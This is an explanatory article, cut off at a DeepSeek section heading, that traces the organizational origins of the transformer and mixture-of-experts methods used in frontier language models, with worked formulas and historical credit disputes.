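# Which organizations originated the key innovations behind frontier language models

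## What counts as an innovation, and what counts as its origin?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Researchers call the most capable ones at any given time frontier models, and an organization that trains models at or near that level is a frontier laboratory. No frontier laboratory invented all the methods it uses. Six methods stand out: the transformer, mixture-of-experts, scaling laws, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning for reasoning. They came from different places, and more than one organization can reasonably claim credit for most of them. Whether a claim holds depends on what counts as an innovation and what counts as its origin, and judging that requires a rough idea of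 how developers build a model.

### How developers make a language model

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, works through a sentence by Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things." After "Intellectual", the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and the training program compares that spread with the word Woolf actually wrote. The size of the error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

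loss = −log p(right token | tokens before it)

If the model gave "freedom" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. The program then nudges the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, and goes on to the next token. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network this way in 2003, and Gundersen sees no conceptual difference between their model and a frontier model today. The differences are in the design of the network, the amount of text and calculation, and the training that comes afterwards.

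Few developers publish the whole process. One exception is the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which in *K2-Horizon* (2026) documented six models together with their data, code and intermediate versions. The largest has about 375 billion parameters. Pretraining, its first and longest phase, trained it to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

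Three of the six innovations are used in pretraining. The network is a transformer, the design Google published in 2017, in which each token draws information from other tokens through attention. It is also a mixture-of-experts, in which most layers contain 192 small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model picks eight of them and adds one that is always on, so only about 23 billion parameters are used per token. The third innovation is the scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute (the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). A run of this size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the team experimented on small models and extrapolated. For example, it found that the best learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, falls roughly as the inverse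 square root of the number of active parameters, and it set the rate for the big models accordingly.

After pretraining, the team trained the model on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, while extending the length of text it can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. The next stage was post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, distinguishes two main kinds of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, at this stage. RLHF rewards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the report calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics or code. The K2 Team relied heavily on automatic scoring. It trained five copies of its largest model to specialize in search, knowledge work, tool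 use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and used a verifier to score what each copy did. It then merged the five into one model and, finally, trained that model to imitate worked examples.

The last of the six, chain of thought, applies when someone uses the model. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more compute per question but lets it solve harder problems. This began as a way of wording prompts, but developers now train models to write out the steps without being told to.

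The K2 Team credits others for most of this design. The transformer and the early mixture-of-experts work came from Google, the arrangement of many small experts came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the layer dimensions of three of the smaller models came from Alibaba's Qwen3. Current models largely combine existing work in this way.

### The organizations

"Google" here covers two research groups, Google Brain and Google Research. DeepMind, a London laboratory, had the same parent company, Alphabet, but was largely independent. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) counts it separately from Google for that reason, which makes sense up to April 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind.

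OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes the GPT models and ChatGPT and has partnered with Microsoft since 2019. Anthropic, founded in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees on its staff, makes Claude. Meta, which owns Facebook, has an AI laboratory and released the Llama models with open weights, meaning anyone may download the learned parameters. DeepSeek also releases its models with open weights. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists changes to the transformer and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO among the company's contributions.

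Companies published the most papers on language models in the early years, but by 2024 Tsinghua University and several other Asian universities had moved to the top of the ranking, according to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025). However, the number of papers an organization publishes is weak evidence of whether its methods were used in the models.

### When a method counts as an innovation

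The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, a guide to measuring innovation, counts an idea, prototype or invention as an innovation only when somebody puts it into use or makes it available for use. For language models, a workable version of this test is to count a method as an innovation if frontier models use it and it lowered their cost or improved their stability or abilities.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) applies a similar test to pretraining. It catalogues 36 methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 implemented, whether or not the papers behind them are famous. Thirteen of the 36 leave the mathematics of the model unchanged and only make the calculation faster or easier to spread over many chips. The test excludes admired ideas that no developer has adopted yet.

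### Why "who invented it?" has several answers

Pre-normalization is a small method whose origin is hard to identify. A neural network trains better if it regularly rescales the numbers passing through it. The 2017 transformer paper placed this step after each layer's computation. Many later models place it before, which is called pre-normalization and makes training more stable. Cottier and colleagues tried to establish who moved it. The survey they started from credits Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli of Facebook. A paper from the chip maker Nvidia instead cites OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, but Cottier and colleagues could find no explicit mention of the method in the BERT paper. The GPT-2 paper cites earlier work on image recognition, which used a different kind of network. The most thorough analysis of the method appeared only in 2020.

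They settled on Baevski and Auli, whose use in a transformer is the earliest known. But Raschka points out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the updated official code for the original transformer puts the step before the layer, while the paper's diagram puts it after.

Each candidate made a real contribution, and crediting a single inventor would hide most of that work. It helps to divide the credit into four stages. The idea is the first description of the method, and the demonstration is the first working result. Scaling-up shows that the method works at large scale, and deployment puts it into a widely used model. One organization may be responsible for all four stages or only one.

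Penicillin was discovered at one organization and developed into a drug at another. In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, at St. Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that a mold had cleared the bacteria around it in a dish. He published the finding the next year, mentioning medical use only in passing, and his assistants could not purify the substance. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* credits Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford with turning it into a drug. In 1940 they protected mice against deadly infections. In February 1941 they injected their first patient, a policeman with huge abscesses, who improved remarkably within days but died after the supply ran out.

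British industry was busy with the war, so Florey took the problem to the United States. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, and found a strain that grew in deep tanks. Drug companies worked out the engineering, and Pfizer opened the first commercial deep-tank plant in March 1944. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. Military patients had priority, but pharmacies could sell the drug from March 15, 1945.

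The honors also went to different stages of the work. Fleming, Florey and Chain shared the Nobel Prize in 1945. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*, Andrew Moyer, who had tried the corn-steep liquor in Peoria, entered the Inventors Hall of Fame. The American Chemical Society's *Pfizer's work on penicillin for World War II* (2008) announced a historic landmark designation for Pfizer's tanks.

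The four stages simplify the history. The Oxford team grew mold in bedpans and milk churns to get enough material for its trials, so some scaling-up came before the demonstration in a patient. The Peoria laboratory had to search for a new mold because the old one produced only traces of penicillin in tanks, and finding one was itself a discovery. The OECD says more generally that innovation is not linear and involves a lot of feedback. The stages are best understood as four kinds of contribution that usually, but not always, come in that order.

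In language models, much of the difference between demonstrating a method and scaling it up is compute. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining the largest K2 model took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some fifty thousand times as much, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. A method that helps at the smaller scale may do nothing at the larger one, so it has to be tested again there. Barnett's figures cover the first paper on each method and, as Barnett acknowledges, may miss this later testing. The catalogue does include some of it. Fill-in-the-middle, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage from the text on either side, has two entries, one for OpenAI's 2022 paper and one for DeepSeek's own trial of the method in 2024.

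The wait between stages can be long. Gundersen estimates that Bengio's 2003 model took roughly a decade to have its full impact, because neural networks were so hard to train at the time. A method can also stop partway. The K2 Team invented a way to apply the mixture-of-experts principle inside attention. *K2-Horizon* reports that a 36-billion-parameter model with this feature nearly matches a conventional 32-billion-parameter one while using a seventh of the active parameters. Ordinary mixture-of-experts layers account for part of that reduction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new feature. The team left the feature out of its 375-billion-parameter model. So far it has been proposed and demonstrated, but nobody has shown it at the largest size.

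### Whose name goes on the work

Each stage must then be credited to an organization. The basic rule is to credit the employer printed on the earliest public version of the paper. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, shows why this rule needs additions. Six of the eight authors give Google addresses, Aidan Gomez gives the University of Toronto, and Illia Polosukhin gives a private e-mail address and no employer. According to the footnotes, Gomez and Polosukhin both did their work at Google, where Gomez had been an intern. Going by the addresses alone would wrongly make the paper a collaboration between Google, Toronto and an independent researcher.

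If a paper includes a note about where the work was done, that note overrides the printed affiliation, so the transformer counts as Google's. Interns' work is generally credited to the host organization because it supplied the project and the computers, though this is somewhat unfair to the university that taught the intern.

Every organization on a joint paper gets full credit. Credit could instead be divided by the number of authors, but that would assume they all contributed equally. Cottier and colleagues also give full credit when counting publications and citations, and the choice made little difference to their results because only 3.6% of the papers in their data involved more than one of the companies they compared. That figure doesn't cover papers that a single company shares with a university. Their ranking includes only industry and leaves out methods with purely academic origins,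 such as Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting parameters during training. A study of where innovations come from, rather than which company leads, has to count universities on the same terms as companies.

When people change jobs, credit for their earlier work stays with the organization where they did it. AlexNet shows how a database can get this wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published the image-recognition network in 2012, and none of them listed a company affiliation. A journal reprinted the paper in 2017, when Sutskever was at OpenAI. OpenAlex, the database that Cottier and colleagues used, credited the reprint to OpenAI, which did not exist in 2012. Cottier and colleagues removed the paper by hand, though with 18,199 citations it was one of the most cited in their collection. By the same rule, Anthropic gets no credit for what its founders did at OpenAI,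 even though they took what they had learned with them.

### What outsiders cannot trace

These rules can be applied only to what somebody has disclosed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models, partly because companies are protecting trade secrets. Downloadable models are only somewhat better documented. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of most of them document their training data and recipes partly or not at all. Missing information also limits the counting studies. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little was known about them, and Barnett looked only at models with open weights.

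The missing information makes organizations that publish a lot look more inventive than equally inventive ones that do not. A publication date is the latest date at which a method can have begun, and a laboratory may have used it privately well before then. Citations also bias the record, because developers tend to cite colleagues. Of the 17 methods that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek itself, and Barnett thinks this tendency probably makes the Chinese share of the catalogue too high.

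Some methods have no traceable origin. For example, when the loss jumps during a long training run, engineers restart from an earlier saved copy of the model. Google reported doing this with its PaLM model in 2022, and the K2 Team now has software that does it automatically. Cottier and colleagues suspected that many other developers had done the same without mentioning it, and dropped the technique from their list.

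## Where did the transformer come from?

Before 2017, most language systems used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, as a running summary. At each step it computes a new state from the current token and the previous state:

h(t) = f(x(t), h(t−1))

This design has two weaknesses. Step 500 cannot start until step 499 has finished, so a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once sits partly idle. Information from an early token also has to survive every update until it is needed. Training has a similar problem, because the error signal used to adjust the parameters tends to shrink as it passes back through the steps. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analyzed this "vanishing gradient" in a 1991 thesis. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term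 memory network (LSTM), which gives the signal a path along which it shrinks much less. LSTMs retain information for longer, but they still process one token at a time.

### Attention for translation

The neural translation systems of 2014 joined two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers) that was the same length however long the sentence was, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this bottleneck explained why long sentences were translated badly. Their encoder keeps a separate vector for every source word, and the decoder uses these vectors through a mechanism they called attention. Before the decoder writes each word, a small network scores how relevant each source word is. The system converts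 the scores into weights that add up to one and gives the decoder the weighted average of the source vectors.

They tested it on English–French translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches human reference translations. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and longer training raised it to 28.45. Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.30. Much of the gap came from rare words outside the network's 30,000-word vocabulary. On sentences without such words, the network scored 36.15 and Moses 35.63. The old design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the best attention model held steady even past 50 words.

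Researchers usually associate this work with Montreal, where Cho and Bengio worked. The paper lists Bahdanau's affiliation as Jacobs University Bremen, so Bremen shares the credit under the affiliation rule. The encoder and decoder were still recurrent networks, with attention added between them.

### How attention works in a transformer

A transformer uses attention within a single text, which researchers call self-attention. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. The query encodes what information would be useful to this token, the key encodes what the token can be matched on, and the value holds the information it passes on. The whole operation is:

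Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked into matrices, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key.

Suppose dₖ is 64, so its square root is 8. The model compares one token's query with the keys of three tokens by taking dot products, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the dot products are 16, 8 and 0, dividing by 8 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The weights are therefore about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the token's output is their weighted sum, (0.76, 0.33).

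Without the division by 8, the first token would take more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large leave almost no gradient to learn from. They chose √dₖ because, if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √dₖ.

Each score depends on only two tokens, so a chip can compute all the scores at once during training. Information can also pass from any token to any other in one step, however far apart they are. But a text of n tokens needs n² scores, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Self-attention usually took less computation than recurrence for the single sentences models handled in 2017, but it takes a very large amount for a context of a million tokens.

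Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer adds a position signal to each token's vector. When it is trained to write text, it also sets the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and stops the model from copying the token it is supposed to predict.

### The parts that already existed

A transformer layer consists of self-attention followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Two borrowed methods surround each of these parts. In the 2017 version, the output of each part is:

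LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

The "x +" is a residual connection, which adds the input back to the result. The part then only has to learn a change to its input, and the error signal has a direct route back through the sum. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia published the method for image recognition in December 2015, in a paper that Vaswani and colleagues cite. In *Five Months in Munich* (2026), the newsletter writer akmaier traces an older lineage from Hochreiter's thesis through the LSTM to Highway Networks, which Rupesh Kumar Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published in May 2015, seven months before the Microsoft paper. Learned gates in a Highway Network's layers control how much of the input passes through, and with the gates fully open the result is a plain residual connection. Microsoft contributed a simpler form, which became the standard.

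Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, rescales the numbers in each token's vector so that every vector has the same average and spread. Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto introduced it in 2016.

Self-attention also predated the transformer. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata used it in 2016 inside an LSTM for machine reading. That year Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Jakob Uszkoreit built one of the few attention models without a recurrent network, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Dot-product scoring had precedents too, and Vaswani and colleagues describe their version as identical to the earlier form except that it divides by √dₖ.

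### What the eight authors added

Uszkoreit also co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others. Its first footnote lists each person's contribution and credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method for representing word position. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested many variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote much of the software that replaced the original code and sped up the research.

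Multi-head attention is the largest technical addition among these. A single attention operation produces one average, which can blur together different kinds of relation between words. The standard transformer therefore runs eight smaller operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results. Each head has its own queries, keys and values of 64 entries, so the total computation is about the same as for one operation with 512 entries. Using a single head lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, and 32 heads also did worse than eight. The form of the position signal mattered far less. "Attention Is All You Need" used sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, but learned positions gave nearly identical results.

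The main experiment tested translation. The team trained on 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs, using one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training). The base model took 12 hours to train and the big model took 3.5 days. The comparison below includes ensembles, which combine the predictions of several separately trained models.

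| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Compute for English–French (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional system | 25.16 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The English–German result was a large improvement. Two years earlier, the best single model in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) had reached 20.9, compared with 20.7 for the phrase-based winner of the 2014 competition. On English–French, the big transformer beat the best ensemble by only half a point, and the base model scored below the older single systems.

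The savings in compute also varied. A Facebook team had built the convolutional system, also to avoid step-by-step calculation. According to *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), its English–French model trained for about 37 days on eight GPUs. That was more than ten times as long as the big transformer took, but part of the gap came from the transformer's newer hardware, and the ratio in FLOP was about 6.5. On English–German, the big transformer used less compute than the ensembles but more than twice as much as a single convolutional model. The base transformer beat every earlier system on that pair with about a third of the single convolutional model's compute.

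The only other task in the paper was parsing English sentences, or working out their grammatical structure. A transformer with little tuning scored 91.3, close to the best comparable result of 91.7. The paper did not test the design as a general language model, the use that made it famous.

### The 1991 claim

Schmidhuber maintains that a kind of transformer existed 26 years earlier. In March 1991, at the Technical University of Munich, Schmidhuber issued a technical report on networks now known as fast weight programmers. A journal version followed, Schmidhuber's *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992). In an ordinary network the weights stay fixed after training. In a fast weight programmer, a "slow" network learns to change the weights of a "fast" network as each input arrives. One version turns each input x into two vectors, a and b, and adds their outer product (a table of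 every entry of a multiplied by every entry of b) to the fast weights W. Leaving aside an activation function applied to the sum, the rule is:

W(i) = W(i−1) + a(i) ⊗ b(i)

y(i) = W(i) x(i)

Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, calls this system the "unnormalized linear Transformer" of 1991.

The algebra behind the name is in Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. If one removes the softmax from attention, each value v simply gets the dot product of its key k and the query q as its weight. The sum can then be regrouped:

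y = Σ v(j) (k(j) · q) = (Σ v(j) ⊗ k(j)) q

The part in brackets is a matrix to which each token adds one outer product. This is the 1991 update with v and k in place of a and b. "Unnormalized" means the weights need not add up to one. In the worked example, using the scores 2, 1 and 0 directly as weights would give (2, 1) instead of (0.76, 0.33). The remaining difference is that the 1991 network had no separate query and used the input itself to retrieve from memory.

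This derivation is correct, but it covers only attention without softmax, and softmax makes a considerable difference. Without it, attention stores key–value pairs in a matrix of fixed size, which can hold only a limited number before they interfere. Schlag and colleagues tested whether networks could recall one value from a list of key–value pairs. With keys of 64 entries, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while softmax attention handled roughly 500. On English–German translation, the standard transformer scored 27.7 and the plain linear one 26.8. The Performer, a more elaborate linear variant, matched the standard score once its memory was eight times as large.

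They also compared models of about 40 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, measuring perplexity (e raised to the average loss), where lower is better. The standard transformer scored 34.1 and the linear one 38.3. These were modern networks with 16 layers and eight heads, so the results are not evidence that the 1991 system could have learned language, and computers at the time were far too slow to test it.

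Schlag and colleagues trace memories built from outer products, like the one in the 1991 report, back to the early 1960s. They explain that the older systems stored given patterns by fixed rules, whereas the 1991 network learned what to store. In Google's transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues cite the LSTM paper but none of the fast-weight work. They may have known about that work anyway, but the reasons they give for using self-attention, which are parallel training and short paths between distant words, do not depend on it.

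Akmaier traces the core computation of linear attention to 1991, and the combination that made attention work on real text to 2017. That seems right. The Munich report has a strong claim to originating linear attention, which is closely related to the transformer's attention but performs differently. Its claim to the transformer as a whole is much weaker.

### The design in 2026

Almost all open-weight models still use attention, but few use the 2017 version unchanged. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies 101 models, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. Three rely mainly on the original multi-head form, including GPT-2 from 2019. Most of the changes save memory. A model generating text has to store keys and values for every earlier token, so the memory it needs grows as the text gets longer. Sixty-five of the models have several query heads share one set of keys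 and values, or use a similar arrangement. Another 24 use multi-head latent attention, a method DeepSeek introduced that compresses the keys and values into a shorter vector.

Of the 101 models, 21 are hybrids, and most of these also belong to one of those two groups. Hybrids combine attention layers with linear-attention or recurrent layers whose memory does not grow. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists examples from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and IBM. The newest entries in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, up to November 23, 2026, all retain some form of attention, though sometimes very little. For example, a 120-billion-parameter model Nvidia released in October has eight attention layers and 40 layers of Mamba-2, a recurrent design.

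Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use softmax attention over the whole text. It also uses no position signals. In November, Moonshot made the 24 softmax layers sparse in its successor, K3.1 Pro. A learned component picks up to 2,048 positions for each query, and the layer computes attention over only those. As a result, no layer of K3.1 Pro applies the 2017 attention formula to the whole of a long text.

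The linear layers in Kimi K3 build on work from the Schmidhuber group. SemiAnalysis (2026) traces them through Gated DeltaNet to DeltaNet, which goes back to a 2021 paper by Schlag and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. They wanted to correct the way linear attention adds new associations on top of old ones. Their network first retrieves the value already stored under a key, then writes only the difference between the old and new values, multiplied by a learned strength between 0 and 1. In the Wikipedia test, this lowered perplexity from 38.3 to 35.5, closing about two thirds of the gap to the standard transformer. IDSIA's claim to this part of current models is much easier to document than the 1991 claim to the transformer.

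The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish the full designs of their current models, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these changes they have adopted.

### Credit by stage

Attention came from Montreal and Bremen, and Google proposed building a whole translation network out of self-attention. The Technical University of Munich was the first to propose the linear form. Google built the first working transformer, using components from Microsoft and Toronto. In 2018, Google and OpenAI both trained transformers on large collections of text, Google with BERT and OpenAI with the first GPT, and OpenAI then built much larger GPT models. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019, but most people first knowingly used a transformer through OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

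## Where did mixture-of-experts models come from?

The feed-forward networks in a transformer's layers hold most of a large model's parameters. Enlarging them lets the model store more but increases the computation needed for every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of that extra computation by replacing a feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts, and using only a few of them for each token. Researchers call a model without this feature dense, because it uses all its parameters for every token.

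### How the router works

A small component called the router chooses the experts. It multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to minus infinity, and converts the result into weights with the softmax function. The layer then adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, each multiplied by its weight:

G(x) = softmax(TopK(xW, k))

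y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two get zero, so the computer doesn't have to run them. This formula comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which also adds random noise to the scores. The router learns along with the rest of the network, because its weights affect the output and therefore the error.

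DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how much computation this saves. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all but the first three of its 61 layers use experts. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, from which the router picks eight per token, so nine experts process each token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, in three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers.

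All experts: 58 × 257 × 44.04 million ≈ 656.5 billion

Experts used per token: 58 × 9 × 44.04 million ≈ 23 billion

The model has 671 billion parameters, which leaves about 14.5 billion for attention, the three ordinary layers and the vocabulary. Nearly all of these are used for every token. Adding them to the 23 billion gives 37.5 billion, slightly more than the reported 37 billion, mainly because each token uses only one row of the table of token vectors. DeepSeek-V3 thus uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token. This doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines and sent each token to at most four of those machines, which limited the traffic between them.

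### Why routers collapse

Without a countermeasure, a router tends to send almost all tokens to a few experts. Experts that happen to receive more tokens early in training improve faster, so the router sends them even more, and the others learn little. Shazeer and colleagues measured this effect in a model with 256 experts. Adding a countermeasure reduced the busiest expert's load from almost 18 times the average to 1.14 times, and lowered the model's perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6.

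Their countermeasure was to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified it to:

penalty = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With four experts and a perfectly even spread, every f and P is 0.25, and the sum multiplied by N is 1. If all the tokens go to one expert and the router gives that expert an average probability of 0.7, the result is 2.8. Training can't adjust f directly, because f comes from counting tokens, but it can lower P, and it pushes P down hardest for the busiest experts.

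The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main task. If the penalty is too strong, the router sends tokens to less suitable experts to balance the load.

### The 1991 idea

The first mixture of experts was designed to prevent interference, which occurs when a network learning one subtask disturbs what it has learned about another. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan at MIT, with Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, described it in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They divided the work among several small networks and trained a gating network, the forerunner of the router, to select which one should handle each case.

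Jacobs and Hinton had already presented the idea at a summer school in Pittsburgh in 1988, and in 1989 Hampshire and Waibel described a similar system for problems whose subtasks are known in advance. Jacobs and colleagues changed how the system learns. Earlier versions scored the blended output of all the experts, so each expert learned to correct the errors of the others. The new version scored each expert on its own answer, which made the experts compete and specialize.

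They tested it on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the test cases correctly, so the mixtures' only advantage was faster learning. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with practically no weight. This was harmless with four vowels, but it would waste most of the parameters in a large language model.

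The 1991 system also ran every expert on every training example, so it did not save computation the way current models do. Researchers went on to develop the idea in several ways. For example, *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) arranged the experts in a tree that splits a problem into smaller and smaller regions. In most of this work, the mixture was the entire model. Shazeer and colleagues credit David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever with making mixtures into layers of a deeper network in 2013, and with suggesting that running only some of the experts could save computation.

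### Google makes it work for language

Shazeer and colleagues give several reasons why nobody had yet made large gains from this suggestion. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at switching between paths through a program. They also work best on large batches, but splitting a batch among experts leaves each with a small one. If 1,000 tokens each go to four of 1,000 experts, an expert receives four tokens on average. Sending tokens between machines is also slow. Earlier experiments had used at most 600,000 images, too little data to make good use of billions of parameters.

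The team kept a single copy of each expert and combined the tokens arriving from all the machines, so each expert got a larger batch. It placed the experts between two LSTM layers because the transformer was still a few months away. On about 829 million words of news sentences, a model with 4.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes through the data. The best earlier model had reached 34.7 with about 17 times as much computation per word.

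The largest models trained on 100 billion words of Google News. A model with 65,536 experts and 68 billion parameters had 39% lower perplexity than an ordinary network using the same computation. The largest, with 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, did worse than the 68-billion-parameter model, possibly because each expert saw too little text. On English–French translation, a model with 8.7 billion parameters scored 40.56 BLEU, compared with 39.92 for Google's existing recurrent system. The big transformer, which had no experts, beat both scores later that year.

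Six of the seven authors worked at Google Brain, including Hinton, who had co-written the 1991 paper. The seventh, Krzysztof Maziarz, was at Jagiellonian University in Poland, so the university shares the credit.

Google then put experts into the transformer. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) replaced every other feed-forward network with a set of experts and sent each token to at most two of them. The model had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU processors, or 22 core-years. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters took six weeks on the same number of cores, about 235 core-years, and translated less well. Increasing the number of parameters 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion, multiplied the core-years needed for training by only 3.6.

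In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues supposed that a router needs to compare at least two experts to learn. The Switch Transformer sends each token to only one, and Fedus and colleagues found that this worked slightly better. In their tests with 128 experts, the fastest model using one expert per token reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours, compared with 68.7 hours for the fastest using two and 131.1 hours for a dense model. They reported pretraining up to seven times as fast as a dense model with the same computing resources, and they built models with up to a trillion parameters.

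Lepikhin and colleagues had trained their model entirely in a slower, more precise number format because training broke down in a faster, less precise one. Fedus and colleagues found that only the router needed the extra precision.

### Mixtral

The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B with open weights in December 2023. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a design close to GShard, with eight experts in every layer, two of which process each token. The model has 47 billion parameters, but each token uses only 13 billion. Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 69.9% for Meta's dense Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Its lead in mathematics was much larger, at 28.4% to 13.8%. The two companies used different training data, so the experts may not account for the whole difference.

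*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Mixtral with showing that a conventional design could go from pretraining to everyday use in a model that anyone could download, but not with introducing a new kind of router.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at what the experts had specialized in and found no obvious division by topic. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The clearer patterns involved syntax. In some layers, for example, the indentation in code always went to the same experts. The word "expert" is therefore somewhat misleading, at least for this model.

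### What DeepSeek changed

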